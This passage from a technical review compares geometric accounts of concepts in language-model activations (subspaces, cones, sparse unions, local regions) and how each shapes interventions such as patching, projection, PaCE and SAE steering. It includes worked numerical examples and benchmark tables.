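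In practice, training is imperfect. Both codes in the retest by Nelson and colleagues had the same number of atoms, so the signed code's higher error on real activations must come from the training or the encoder.

### Which baselines help

Several baselines correct for part of this flexibility:

- A random dictionary of the same size, like the one in the J-space study, has the same 307 bits of choice.
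- A rotated copy of the real dictionary also preserves the angles between atoms, and so the redundancy among near-synonyms. The J-space study used one to test attention heads, but not to measure fit.
- Random atoms with the same covariance as the activations are a stricter control than evenly spread ones.
- Signed codes show whether a sign restriction loses accuracy, provided that researchers also look for opposite atoms in the nonnegative dictionary.
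- Principal components at equal description length show whether choosing atoms separately for each activation is worth its cost.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether autoencoders beat random baselines, including frozen ones, in which part of the autoencoder stays unchanged during training.

These comparisons count the bits needed for each activation but not those needed for the dictionary. In 5,000 dimensions, 50,000 atoms contain 250 million numbers, compared with 300,000 for 60 principal components. A large learned dictionary can therefore overfit, so researchers should measure its error on new data. The J-lens vectors are less likely to overfit in this way because Anthropic's researchers computed them from effects on the model's output rather than by minimising reconstruction error.

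Flexibility affects labels as well as reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues bound the number of concepts that can each have their own set of at most k atoms. By their formula, 182 atoms provide enough sets of up to three for a million concepts. They note that this is only an upper limit, because different sets need not be active on different inputs. Still, a researcher who searches that many combinations will probably find one that matches a concept in the data searched. The match is weak evidence unless it also holds on examples not used in the search.

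### Why a successful intervention cannot decide

A vector that changes the output in the intended way might seem to be one that the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this does not follow. They studied subspace patching, in which researchers run a model on inputs A and B and replace the component of B's activation along a unit vector v with the component from A:

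h_B + (⟨v, h_A⟩ − ⟨v, h_B⟩)v.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. Its hidden activation is h = (x, 0, x), and its output is 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The third coordinate carries the number to the output. They call the first coordinate disconnected because it varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

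Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 nevertheless copies the number exactly. If x is 1 for B and 5 for A, the patch changes B's activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected coordinate but reaches the output through the dormant one, a route the network never uses on its own.

This vector would also pass the two main tests from the search for truth cones. Adding it raises the output, and ablating it changes (1, 0, 1) to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which lowers the output to 0. Any nonnegative mixture of this vector and (0, 0, 1) also raises the output when added and lowers it to zero or below when ablated. A search could therefore report a two-dimensional cone in a network that carries its signal along one coordinate.

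Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first and tested it in two places:

| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the correct name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
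| Whole hidden layer of a feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model gives the wrong name a higher score on average. In the feed-forward layer, removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. The layer has 3,072 dimensions, and the matrix after it removes at least 2,304 of them, so the layer has many disconnected directions. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patching there is less prone to the illusion.

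### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, whereas their own search in the residual stream changed about 70%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure log odds, because a signal may be spread across several components, and changing one of them may not change the answer. Wu and colleagues object that this measure would count a drop in the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 as roughly a 50% effect, even though the answer stays the same.

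Wu and colleagues' main argument is that the test would reject even a direction that everybody agrees is right. In the small network, the faithful direction (0, 0, 1) has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on using the remaining part at its reduced length of about 0.45, but patching along a subspace requires a unit vector. When the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, patching along it changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy, which Wu and colleagues expect it to increase. The test still does not distinguish the two directions in this network, because the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves exactly the same vector after rescaling and also passes.

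Wu and colleagues make a stronger point about data. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way may only insert one answer. Fitting a direction to many examples and testing it on others would show whether it represents something more general.

For claims about cones, steering is weaker evidence than patching. Steering adds a vector v even if the model's activations never vary along it, while a patch along v does nothing unless the two activations differ along v. In the small network, adding 2 to the dormant coordinate changes the output from 1 to 5, although that coordinate is zero for every input. The truth, refusal and J-space studies edit the residual stream, which avoids the most serious part of the feed-forward problem. Their edits still need a check that natural activations vary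 along the same vectors and that later layers use this variation.

### Covering activations with local regions

There is a further alternative to a single subspace and a union of cones: many small regions, each with its own centre and directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fit such regions with a mixture of factor analysers. In region i, an activation is

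x = μ_i + W_i·z + noise,

where μ_i is the region's centre, the columns of W_i are its local directions, and z holds weights of either sign. Training adjusts the regions to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The model then assigns each new activation to the regions that best explain it, usually with most of the weight on one.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 of these models on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, both from 2024, using 100 million activations for each. The models had 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. Choosing one of 32,000 regions takes 15 bits, far fewer than choosing 25 atoms, but a model with that many regions must store 352,000 vectors.

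The methods were compared on tasks that each require changing one variable inside the model. In the first three tasks in the table, the variable is the continent, language or country associated with an entity. In the last, it is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Scores are accuracies in percent.

| Model and task | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Local regions | Learned mask | Learned subspace |
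|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
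| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The last two methods learn from labelled examples. Among the others, local regions did best on seven of the eight tasks. Between principal components, whose weights can take either sign, and autoencoders, whose weights are never negative, each did better on four tasks, so the results favour neither a fixed subspace nor a union of cones. The comparison is also confounded because Shafran and colleagues fitted the regions to the benchmark's own training data but took the other scores from the benchmark's creators.

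Repeating the test on Gemma with only the centres of the regions left the scores for continent, language and country almost unchanged, at 86, 64 and 59, but lowered the multiple-choice score from 80 to 39. Facts about an entity therefore seem to depend mostly on which region an activation is in, while the position of a multiple-choice answer depends on where the activation lies within the region.

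On Gemma, steering towards a region's centre had roughly twice the median score of steering with autoencoder atoms. On Llama, its median was about a third higher, except at one of the two layers. But the two methods also edit the activation differently, because steering with a centre moves it towards a fixed point, whereas steering with an atom adds a vector. The result is consistent with the finding by Appapogu and colleagues that the offset accounts for much of a subspace's success. For the concept of days, however, the best single region scored below every affine subspace on all four of their models.

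Transfer was uneven. On Gemma-3-1B, the best region led the model to name 65 countries outside the data that Appapogu and colleagues had collected for the concept, compared with 36 for the best affine subspace. For vehicles, the counts were 35 for the best region and 76 for the best subspace. The result for countries is weak evidence of transfer, because the regions were learned from a large collection of general text that presumably mentions most of these countries.

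Shafran and colleagues also labelled the two ends of each local direction separately, using the 12 texts with the highest weights and the 12 with the lowest, and found both ends interpretable. This is evidence for signed variation within a region. But a negative weight only means a value below the region's average, and the two ends need not be opposites.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

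None of these comparisons varies the signs and the choice of atoms separately while keeping the description length fixed. An experiment that does so could proceed as follows:

1. Use an open model from 2025 or later, such as Gemma-3-27B, and three different kinds of concept: gender, animals and refusal. Record activations at one middle layer for texts that express each concept to varying degrees and for texts on the same topics that do not. Keep some topics and whole groups of values, such as birds, for testing.
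2. Subtract the average activation over the texts without the concept, so that zero means "absent". Fit the four codes from the table at about 480 bits per activation, along with local regions and random atoms with the activations' covariance. Measure the error on the test data.
3. For each vector in the signed codes, check which weights occur in the test data. Then change the weight in steps from twice its usual size, through zero, to an equally large negative value. Have judges who don't know the weight decide whether the output expresses the concept, its opposite, something unrelated or nonsense. Compare this with random edits of the same size.
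4. Choose five vectors that each steer the concept. Sample mixtures with all 32 combinations of signs, at equal length and evenly across directions. For each mixture, record its inner product with the best single direction for the concept.
5. Build texts that bring in between one and 60 unrelated concepts, and count how many atoms improve the reconstruction more than random atoms do.
6. Run the whole procedure on artificial activations with known shapes, including a model with only one direction and a threshold. If it reports a five-dimensional cone there, a cone in the real model is not evidence for the cone account.

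The sign of the weights and the number of active atoms are separate properties, so any combination of results is possible. For example, weights of both signs with a stable limit on the number of active atoms would favour a union of subspaces. The answer may also differ between concepts, such as gender and animals.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Natural weights fall on both sides of zero, and the two sides have opposite meanings | A line or subspace |
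| Natural weights are zero or positive, and pushing them below zero never produces an opposite | A ray or cone |
| The negative side has an unrelated meaning | Two concepts that share a line through superposition |
| The inner product with one direction predicts which mixtures work | One direction, even if the working vectors fill a cone |
| Nonnegative mixtures work better than that inner product predicts, mixtures with negative weights fail, and natural examples vary across the cone | A single-concept cone |
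| Mixtures with every combination of signs express the concept or its values, and natural examples vary in all these directions | A subspace with several dimensions |
| The number of active atoms levels off as texts bring in more concepts, and nonnegative sparse codes beat fixed ones on test data without relying on opposite pairs | A sparse union of cones |
| The number of active atoms keeps rising, and fixed codes fit the test data at least as well | A fixed subspace or cone |
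| Local regions have the lowest test error, and steering works near their centres but fails farther out | Bounded regions |

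## How each account changes an intervention

Researchers often edit a concept before anyone has established its shape. The three accounts imply different edits, and an edit that suits one can do damage if another is right.

| Account | Removing a concept | Adding it | Exchanging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear subspace | Apply one fixed projection to every activation | Add a vector from the subspace, with either sign | Replace the component in the subspace with the one from another input |
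| Single-concept cone | Subtract the nearest point in the cone | Add any nonnegative mixture of the generators | Subtract the nearest point, then add a vector from another concept's cone |
| Sparse union of cones | Find the active set at each token, then set one weight to zero | Raise the weight on one atom | Move the weight from one atom to another |

### One activation, three edits

With v1 = (1, 0) and v2 = (0.6, 0.8) again, the activation x = 2·v1 + v2 is (2.6, 0.8). Its inner product with v2 is 2.2, although the weight on v2 is only 1, because 2·v1 contributes the other 1.2.

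| Edit | Result | Weights on v1 and v2 | Inner product with v2 | Right if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out v2 | (1.28, −0.96) | 2 and −1.2 | 0 | The concept is the line through v2 |
| Subtract the coded amount of v2 | (2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1.2 | v1 and v2 are atoms for different concepts |
| Remove the span of v1 and v2 | (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | v1 and v2 belong to the same concept |

If the concept is a line, everything along v2 counts as the concept, so the projection is right to remove all 2.2.

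Suppose instead that v1 stands for "apple" and v2 for "red". The projection then removes too much and leaves a weight of −1.2 on "red", which takes the activation out of the cone. It also changes the activation for an apple that isn't red, moving 2·v1 to the same point, (1.28, −0.96). Subtracting the coded amount gives (2, 0), the activation for an apple that isn't red. After this subtraction, a probe along v2 still reads 1.2, all of it from "apple". The probe (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to v1, reads 1 before either edit, 0 after the subtraction and −1.2 after the projection.

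If v1 and v2 express the same concept, deleting v2 leaves 2·v1, which still expresses it. Only the third edit removes the concept. The subspace and the single-concept cone give the same result here because x lies inside the cone, but their results can differ for activations outside it.

A probe may still be able to recover "red" after either of the first two edits. Suppose half of a dataset consists of red apples at 2·v1 + v2, and the other half consists of things at v1 that are less apple-like and not red. Subtraction moves the halves to (2, 0) and (1, 0), while projection moves them to (1.28, −0.96) and (0.64, −0.48). In both cases, a linear probe can still separate the halves by the amount of "apple". LEACE would send both halves to the same point, but this would also delete a real difference in "apple".

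### Why the active set matters

With only two atoms, subtracting the coded amount is also a fixed linear edit, which multiplies v2 by the reading from the probe (0, 1.25) and subtracts the result. This stops working when there are more atoms than dimensions. If we add v3 = (0, 1), the activation 2·v2 + v3 is (1.2, 2.6), and the same probe gives 3.25 instead of 2 because v3 also contributes to the reading. Subtracting 3.25·v2 leaves (−0.75, 0) instead of the correct result, (0, 1). Getting the correct result requires first identifying v2 and v3 as the active atoms.

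A mistake at this step can be worse than an imprecise projection. In the earlier example, greedy pursuit codes v1 + v3 = (1, 1) as 0.25·v1 + 1.25·v2. Deleting v2 from this code leaves (0.25, 0). The edit removes all of v3 and most of v1, even though the activation did not contain v2. Trying to delete v3 has no effect, because v3 is not in the code.

Such mistakes are a practical concern with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Nelson and colleagues found that active sets are unstable, so two SAEs trained on the same activations would often lead to different edits.

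### Adding and exchanging

A single-concept cone is most useful for adding a concept, because it lets a researcher choose the direction of the added vector and not only its strength, as with a single ray. Suppose v1 and v2 both make a model refuse, and some unrelated behaviour depends on the inner product with u = (0.6, −0.8). Adding v1 raises that inner product by 0.6, and adding v2 lowers it by 0.28. Adding the mixture 0.28·v1 + 0.6·v2 = (0.64, 0.48) leaves it unchanged. If every mixture in the cone produces refusal, a researcher can use this one to avoid the side effect.

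The cone is less helpful for removing a concept. In the searches for truth and refusal cones, ablating one vector was often enough to change the model's behaviour. That would be surprising if the activation held separate amounts of the concept along several perpendicular generators, each sufficient on its own. This suggests that those cones are a better description of which edits work than of where the model stores the concept.

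Overlap between vectors matters again when an intervention swaps two weights. Swapping the weights in x gives v1 + 2·v2 = (2.2, 1.6). Someone who mistook the inner products, 2.6 and 2.2, for the weights would move only their difference, 0.4, from v1 to v2 and end up with 1.6·v1 + 1.4·v2. The coordinate swap in the J-space study avoids this error by solving for both weights together.

### Parsimonious Concept Engineering

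The most developed example of a sparse edit is Parsimonious Concept Engineering, or PaCE. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) built its dictionary from the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts. They had GPT-4 write about 30 short scenarios for each word, recorded the model's activations on them, and computed the differences from activations on other words' scenarios. The first principal component of those differences, scaled to length 1, became the word's concept vector. For each task, GPT-4 judged which concepts were undesirable.

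The edit itself has three steps, which PaCE carries out in 19 layers:

1. Find the weights c that minimise ½‖x − Dc‖² + α(τ‖c‖₁ + ½(1 − τ)‖c‖²), where the columns of D are 10,000 concept vectors and ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.
2. Set the weights of the 50 most undesirable concepts to zero.
3. Rebuild the activation from the remaining weights and add back whatever the dictionary did not explain.

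The penalty in the first step is an elastic net, whose ‖c‖₁ term makes many weights exactly zero but also shrinks the others. With Luo and colleagues' settings, α = 0.05 and τ = 0.95, the weights in the small example are about 1.96 and 0.97 instead of 2 and 1. Deleting v2 therefore leaves about 3% of it behind.

PaCE allows negative weights, so its geometry is closer to a union of subspaces than to a union of cones. Negative weights are hard to avoid because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, as Luo and colleagues note. In one decomposition, *PaCE* shows a prompt whose activation points towards "irrational" and against "conclusive". Negative weights create a problem for removal that an edit based on cones would avoid, because it would never assign them. If the vector for "harmful" points towards harm and has a weight of −0.5, setting the weight to zero makes the activation more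 harmful.

The method also depends on which concepts the dictionary contains. If "apple" is missing, the best code for the red apple is 2.2·v2, and deleting "red" gives the same result as the projection. Luo and colleagues prove that projection is the special case in which the dictionary contains only the undesirable concepts and there is no penalty. They argue that a large dictionary also helps with ambiguous words. In a sentence about killing time, "spend" and "time" can account for the activation, so the code can omit "kill".

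In one respect, PaCE is less adaptive than a sparse union requires. It computes the weights once, just before the model writes its first token, and then subtracts the same vector at every token of the response. This is ordinary vector addition with a vector chosen for the prompt, so it cannot adjust if the active concepts change partway through the response.

### How PaCE compares with simpler edits

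Luo and colleagues tested PaCE on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of LLaMA-2 (2023). They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and kept only those that had worked on the unedited model. The table shows the models' safety scores, averaged over nine categories of harm, and their accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Method | Safety, 7B | Safety, 13B | MMLU, 7B | MMLU, 13B | Seconds per token, 7B |
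|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.0 | 16.6 | 43.4 | 54.9 | 0.041 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 64.8 | 58.7 | 15.4 | 52.1 | not given |
| Vector addition | 59.2 | 69.9 | 29.0 | 51.6 | 0.062 |
| Projection | 58.9 | 62.1 | 34.1 | 52.9 | 0.514 |
| PaCE | 72.0 | 96.5 | 37.1 | 54.1 | 0.119 |

PaCE had the best average safety on both models and lost less accuracy on MMLU than the other methods. But it removed 50 concepts, while vector addition and projection each targeted only "harmful". When Luo and colleagues had PaCE remove "harmful" alone from the 7B model, its safety score was 57.6, no better than the scores of the simpler edits. The score rose to 65.1 with ten concepts and to 76.5 with 50. The 76.5 differs from the 72.0 in the table, so the two experiments may not be strictly comparable. Still, much of PaCE's advantage may come from removing more concepts.

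Luo and colleagues argue that applying the simpler edits to 50 concepts would move the activations too far and damage the model's language. This is plausible for vector addition, where the sizes of 50 subtractions add up. It is less plausible for projection, because the 50 vectors span at most 50 of the 7B model's 4,096 dimensions. Projecting out that span would be a fairer baseline.

Tests of the penalty in PaCE also raise doubts about how much sparsity contributes. With τ = 0, the ‖c‖₁ term disappears, so PaCE gives nearly all 10,000 concepts some weight. The weights and the edit are then fixed linear functions of the activation. This version scored 68.9 on safety, compared with 72.0 for the best setting and 66.5 for τ = 1, which keeps only the ‖c‖₁ term. Selecting active concepts for each prompt therefore added about three points at most.

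Greedy pursuit gave similar evidence. Its safety score rose from 63.1 with 50 atoms to 70.8 with 200, while the time per decomposition rose from 0.045 to 0.749 seconds, compared with 0.411 seconds for the elastic net. If an activation contained only a few dozen concepts, we would not expect 200 atoms to work better than 50. But the score may also have risen because a longer code has more room for the undesirable concepts, and the edit can only delete concepts that are in the code.

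PaCE's advantage was smaller on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests with text added by an algorithm to get the model to comply. On the 7B model, PaCE scored 96.7, vector addition 94.5 and projection 92.8. Luo and colleagues suggest that these attacks involve simpler harmful concepts than jailbreaks based on stories and role play. If so, a sparse edit is most useful when harmful and harmless concepts are mixed.

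Projecting out one vector took eight times as long per token as vector addition, probably because of the implementation. Projection requires one inner product and one subtraction, so the two should take about the same time.

### AxBench: one vector per concept

PaCE's tests covered a few broad aims such as safety. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for steering towards hundreds of specific concepts, using descriptions of SAE atoms as the concepts. It samples 500 concepts for each of two layers in the 2024 models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, the methods could learn from 144 examples, half of which expressed it.

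To test steering, they gave the models ordinary instructions and had a language model judge the responses. The scoring resembles MAxBench's, but without the diversity score. The final score is the harmonic mean of the ratings for concept, instruction-following and fluency. They chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and tested it on the other half.

For steering, putting the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Among the edits to activations, only ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, was competitive with these. It learns one vector for both detecting the concept and steering towards it. SAEs did worse than both ReFT-r1 and the difference of means. For detecting concepts, methods such as the difference of means did best, and SAEs were again not competitive.

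These rankings are weak evidence about the shape of concepts. All the activation methods except the SAEs learn a single vector for each concept, and steering with an SAE atom also uses one vector, so AxBench compares ways of finding a vector. The SAEs were also at a disadvantage, because the other methods learned from labelled examples while the SAE atoms had automatically generated descriptions that may be wrong.

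### Choosing atoms by what they do

An atom can respond to a concept without being useful for steering a model towards it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) credits Arad and colleagues (2025) with distinguishing input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model reads, from output features, which have an understandable effect on what it writes. Researchers who choose an atom for steering by looking at the texts that activate it can therefore choose the wrong one.

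In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected atoms using both kinds of evidence. They matched atoms to the tags users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and dropped atoms that scored low on Arad and colleagues' measure of output effect. SAE steering with the remaining atoms came close to the AxBench result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but performed worse than prompting.

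This shows that SAEs contain some good steering atoms. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between atoms and tags, so their result doesn't show that a researcher can find a good atom for any given concept, which is what AxBench tests. They also chose the steering strength separately for each atom, while AxBench, by their account, used one value for all. They found signs that SAEs with many active atoms can steer as well as sparser ones, contrary to earlier work.

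Their edit is called clamping. It sets the weight of atom f to a fixed value a while keeping the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If z_f is the atom's original weight and d_f its vector, this simplifies to

x + (a − z_f)·d_f.

The red apple's activation is 2·v1 + v2. Clamping the coefficient of v2 to 3 gives 2·v1 + 3·v2, while adding 3·v2 gives 2·v1 + 4·v2. Under the sparse-union account, the way to remove a concept is to clamp its coefficient to 0. For steering, Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the atom's coefficient to a high value at every token, whether or not the atom was active there. This is much more like adding a fixed vector than like changing which atoms are active.

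### The same atom, different effects

Even a well-chosen atom may not have a consistent effect. Hoang and colleagues removed one atom at a time from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and measured how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They repeated this in up to 64 contexts per atom to test whether the changes pointed in the same direction.

Atoms rarely had effects along a single direction. Of the 10,632 atoms that were involved in recalling a city's country and had enough data, only 25 did. About 19% had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several dimensions. Another 239 atoms were active in tasks such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt. Only three of these had effects along a single direction, and three more had effects in a low-dimensional subspace. The effects of the rest were diffuse or fit none of the categories.

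The edit always moves the activation along the atom's own vector, so the variation must come from later layers. An atom that helps copy words should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. It can therefore form a perfect ray in the edited layer without having a fixed direction in the output. This is consistent with all three accounts, because they describe activations in one layer.

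Steering can succeed even when its effects vary. An edit that makes a model write about animals, for example, should favour different words in different sentences. But the result does show that a few examples are not enough to predict an atom's effect.

Removing several atoms together had clearer effects. In one task, the model had to learn from the prompt which pairs of words stood for which answer. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine atoms that were active in almost all the examples, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other atoms with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average. A task can depend heavily on a small set of active atoms, even if the individual atoms have no stable effect on the output.

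### Concepts split among neighbouring atoms

An SAE often divides one concept among several similar atoms, so editing only one of them misses part of the concept. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tried to recover the missing parts. Existing methods rank atoms by how differently they behave on good and bad examples, then keep the top k. Liu and colleagues give some of those k places to the nearest neighbours of the top atoms, with less weight for neighbours whose vectors are less similar.

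Adding this step to four selection methods raised success rates in all 24 comparisons on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. The comparisons covered three aims: avoiding toxic text, controlling sentiment, and controlling which source a model relies on when sources conflict. The largest gain was from 80.8% to 85.3%, for avoiding toxic text on Llama-2-7B. On the newer Gemma-3-12B (2025), 11 of 12 comparisons improved, none by more than three points.

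Similar vectors did not always have similar descriptions. One of the top atoms for toxic text had a description about differing values in relationships, while its neighbours' descriptions were about women's health at work and programming errors. Automatic descriptions can be wrong, so it is hard to tell whether the neighbours differ in meaning or are mislabelled.

The original SAE methods beat a plain difference of means in 20 of the 24 comparisons on the two older models. Liu and colleagues select many atoms using labelled examples, while AxBench selects one using its description, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues add the atoms typical of good examples, subtract those typical of bad ones, and add the resulting vector to the activations. The dictionary helps them find a better vector, but they add it without checking which atoms are active. The edit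 can therefore subtract an inactive atom, which gives that atom a negative weight and takes the activation out of the cone.

### What the edits cost to run

A fixed projection along one vector takes about 10,000 multiplications per token in a layer with 5,000 dimensions. Scoring 50,000 atoms, as an SAE encoder does, takes 250 million. A greedy pursuit for 25 atoms takes about 25 times that many unless it uses shortcuts. The computation is repeated at every edited layer, which may be why the steering methods above mostly use one vector chosen in advance.

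Editing with a single-concept cone takes little compute because it adds one fixed vector, but finding the cone requires a separate training run for each concept and layer. The truth results showed that this search can fail or return a poor cone. LEACE needs only labelled examples of the concept, not a search.

The table matches common aims to the designs that the evidence supports best.

| Aim | Design | Reason | Main risk |
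|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed erasure of a labelled concept | LEACE at every layer | Its guarantee covers every linear probe | Deletes correlated concepts, and nonlinear readers may still recover the label |
| Light steering | One vector from labelled examples, at the lowest strength that works | Cheap, and needs no dictionary | The effect varies with context, and a prompt may work better |
| Steering with few side effects | A mixture from a single-concept cone | Offers a choice among vectors that work | The search may fail, or untested mixtures may not work |
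| Exchange of one item | Solve for both weights, then swap them | Leaves the rest of the activation alone | Parts of the concept outside the two vectors stay behind |
| Removal of one concept among overlapping ones | Sparse code, then subtraction | Can spare the concepts that overlap with it | Wrong active sets, missing atoms and computing time |
| Monitoring a known concept | A linear probe trained on labelled examples | Simple probes beat SAEs on AxBench | Overlapping concepts cause false alarms |
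| Monitoring for unexpected concepts | A sparse code or the J-lens | Nobody has to name the concept in advance | Misses concepts that have no atom |
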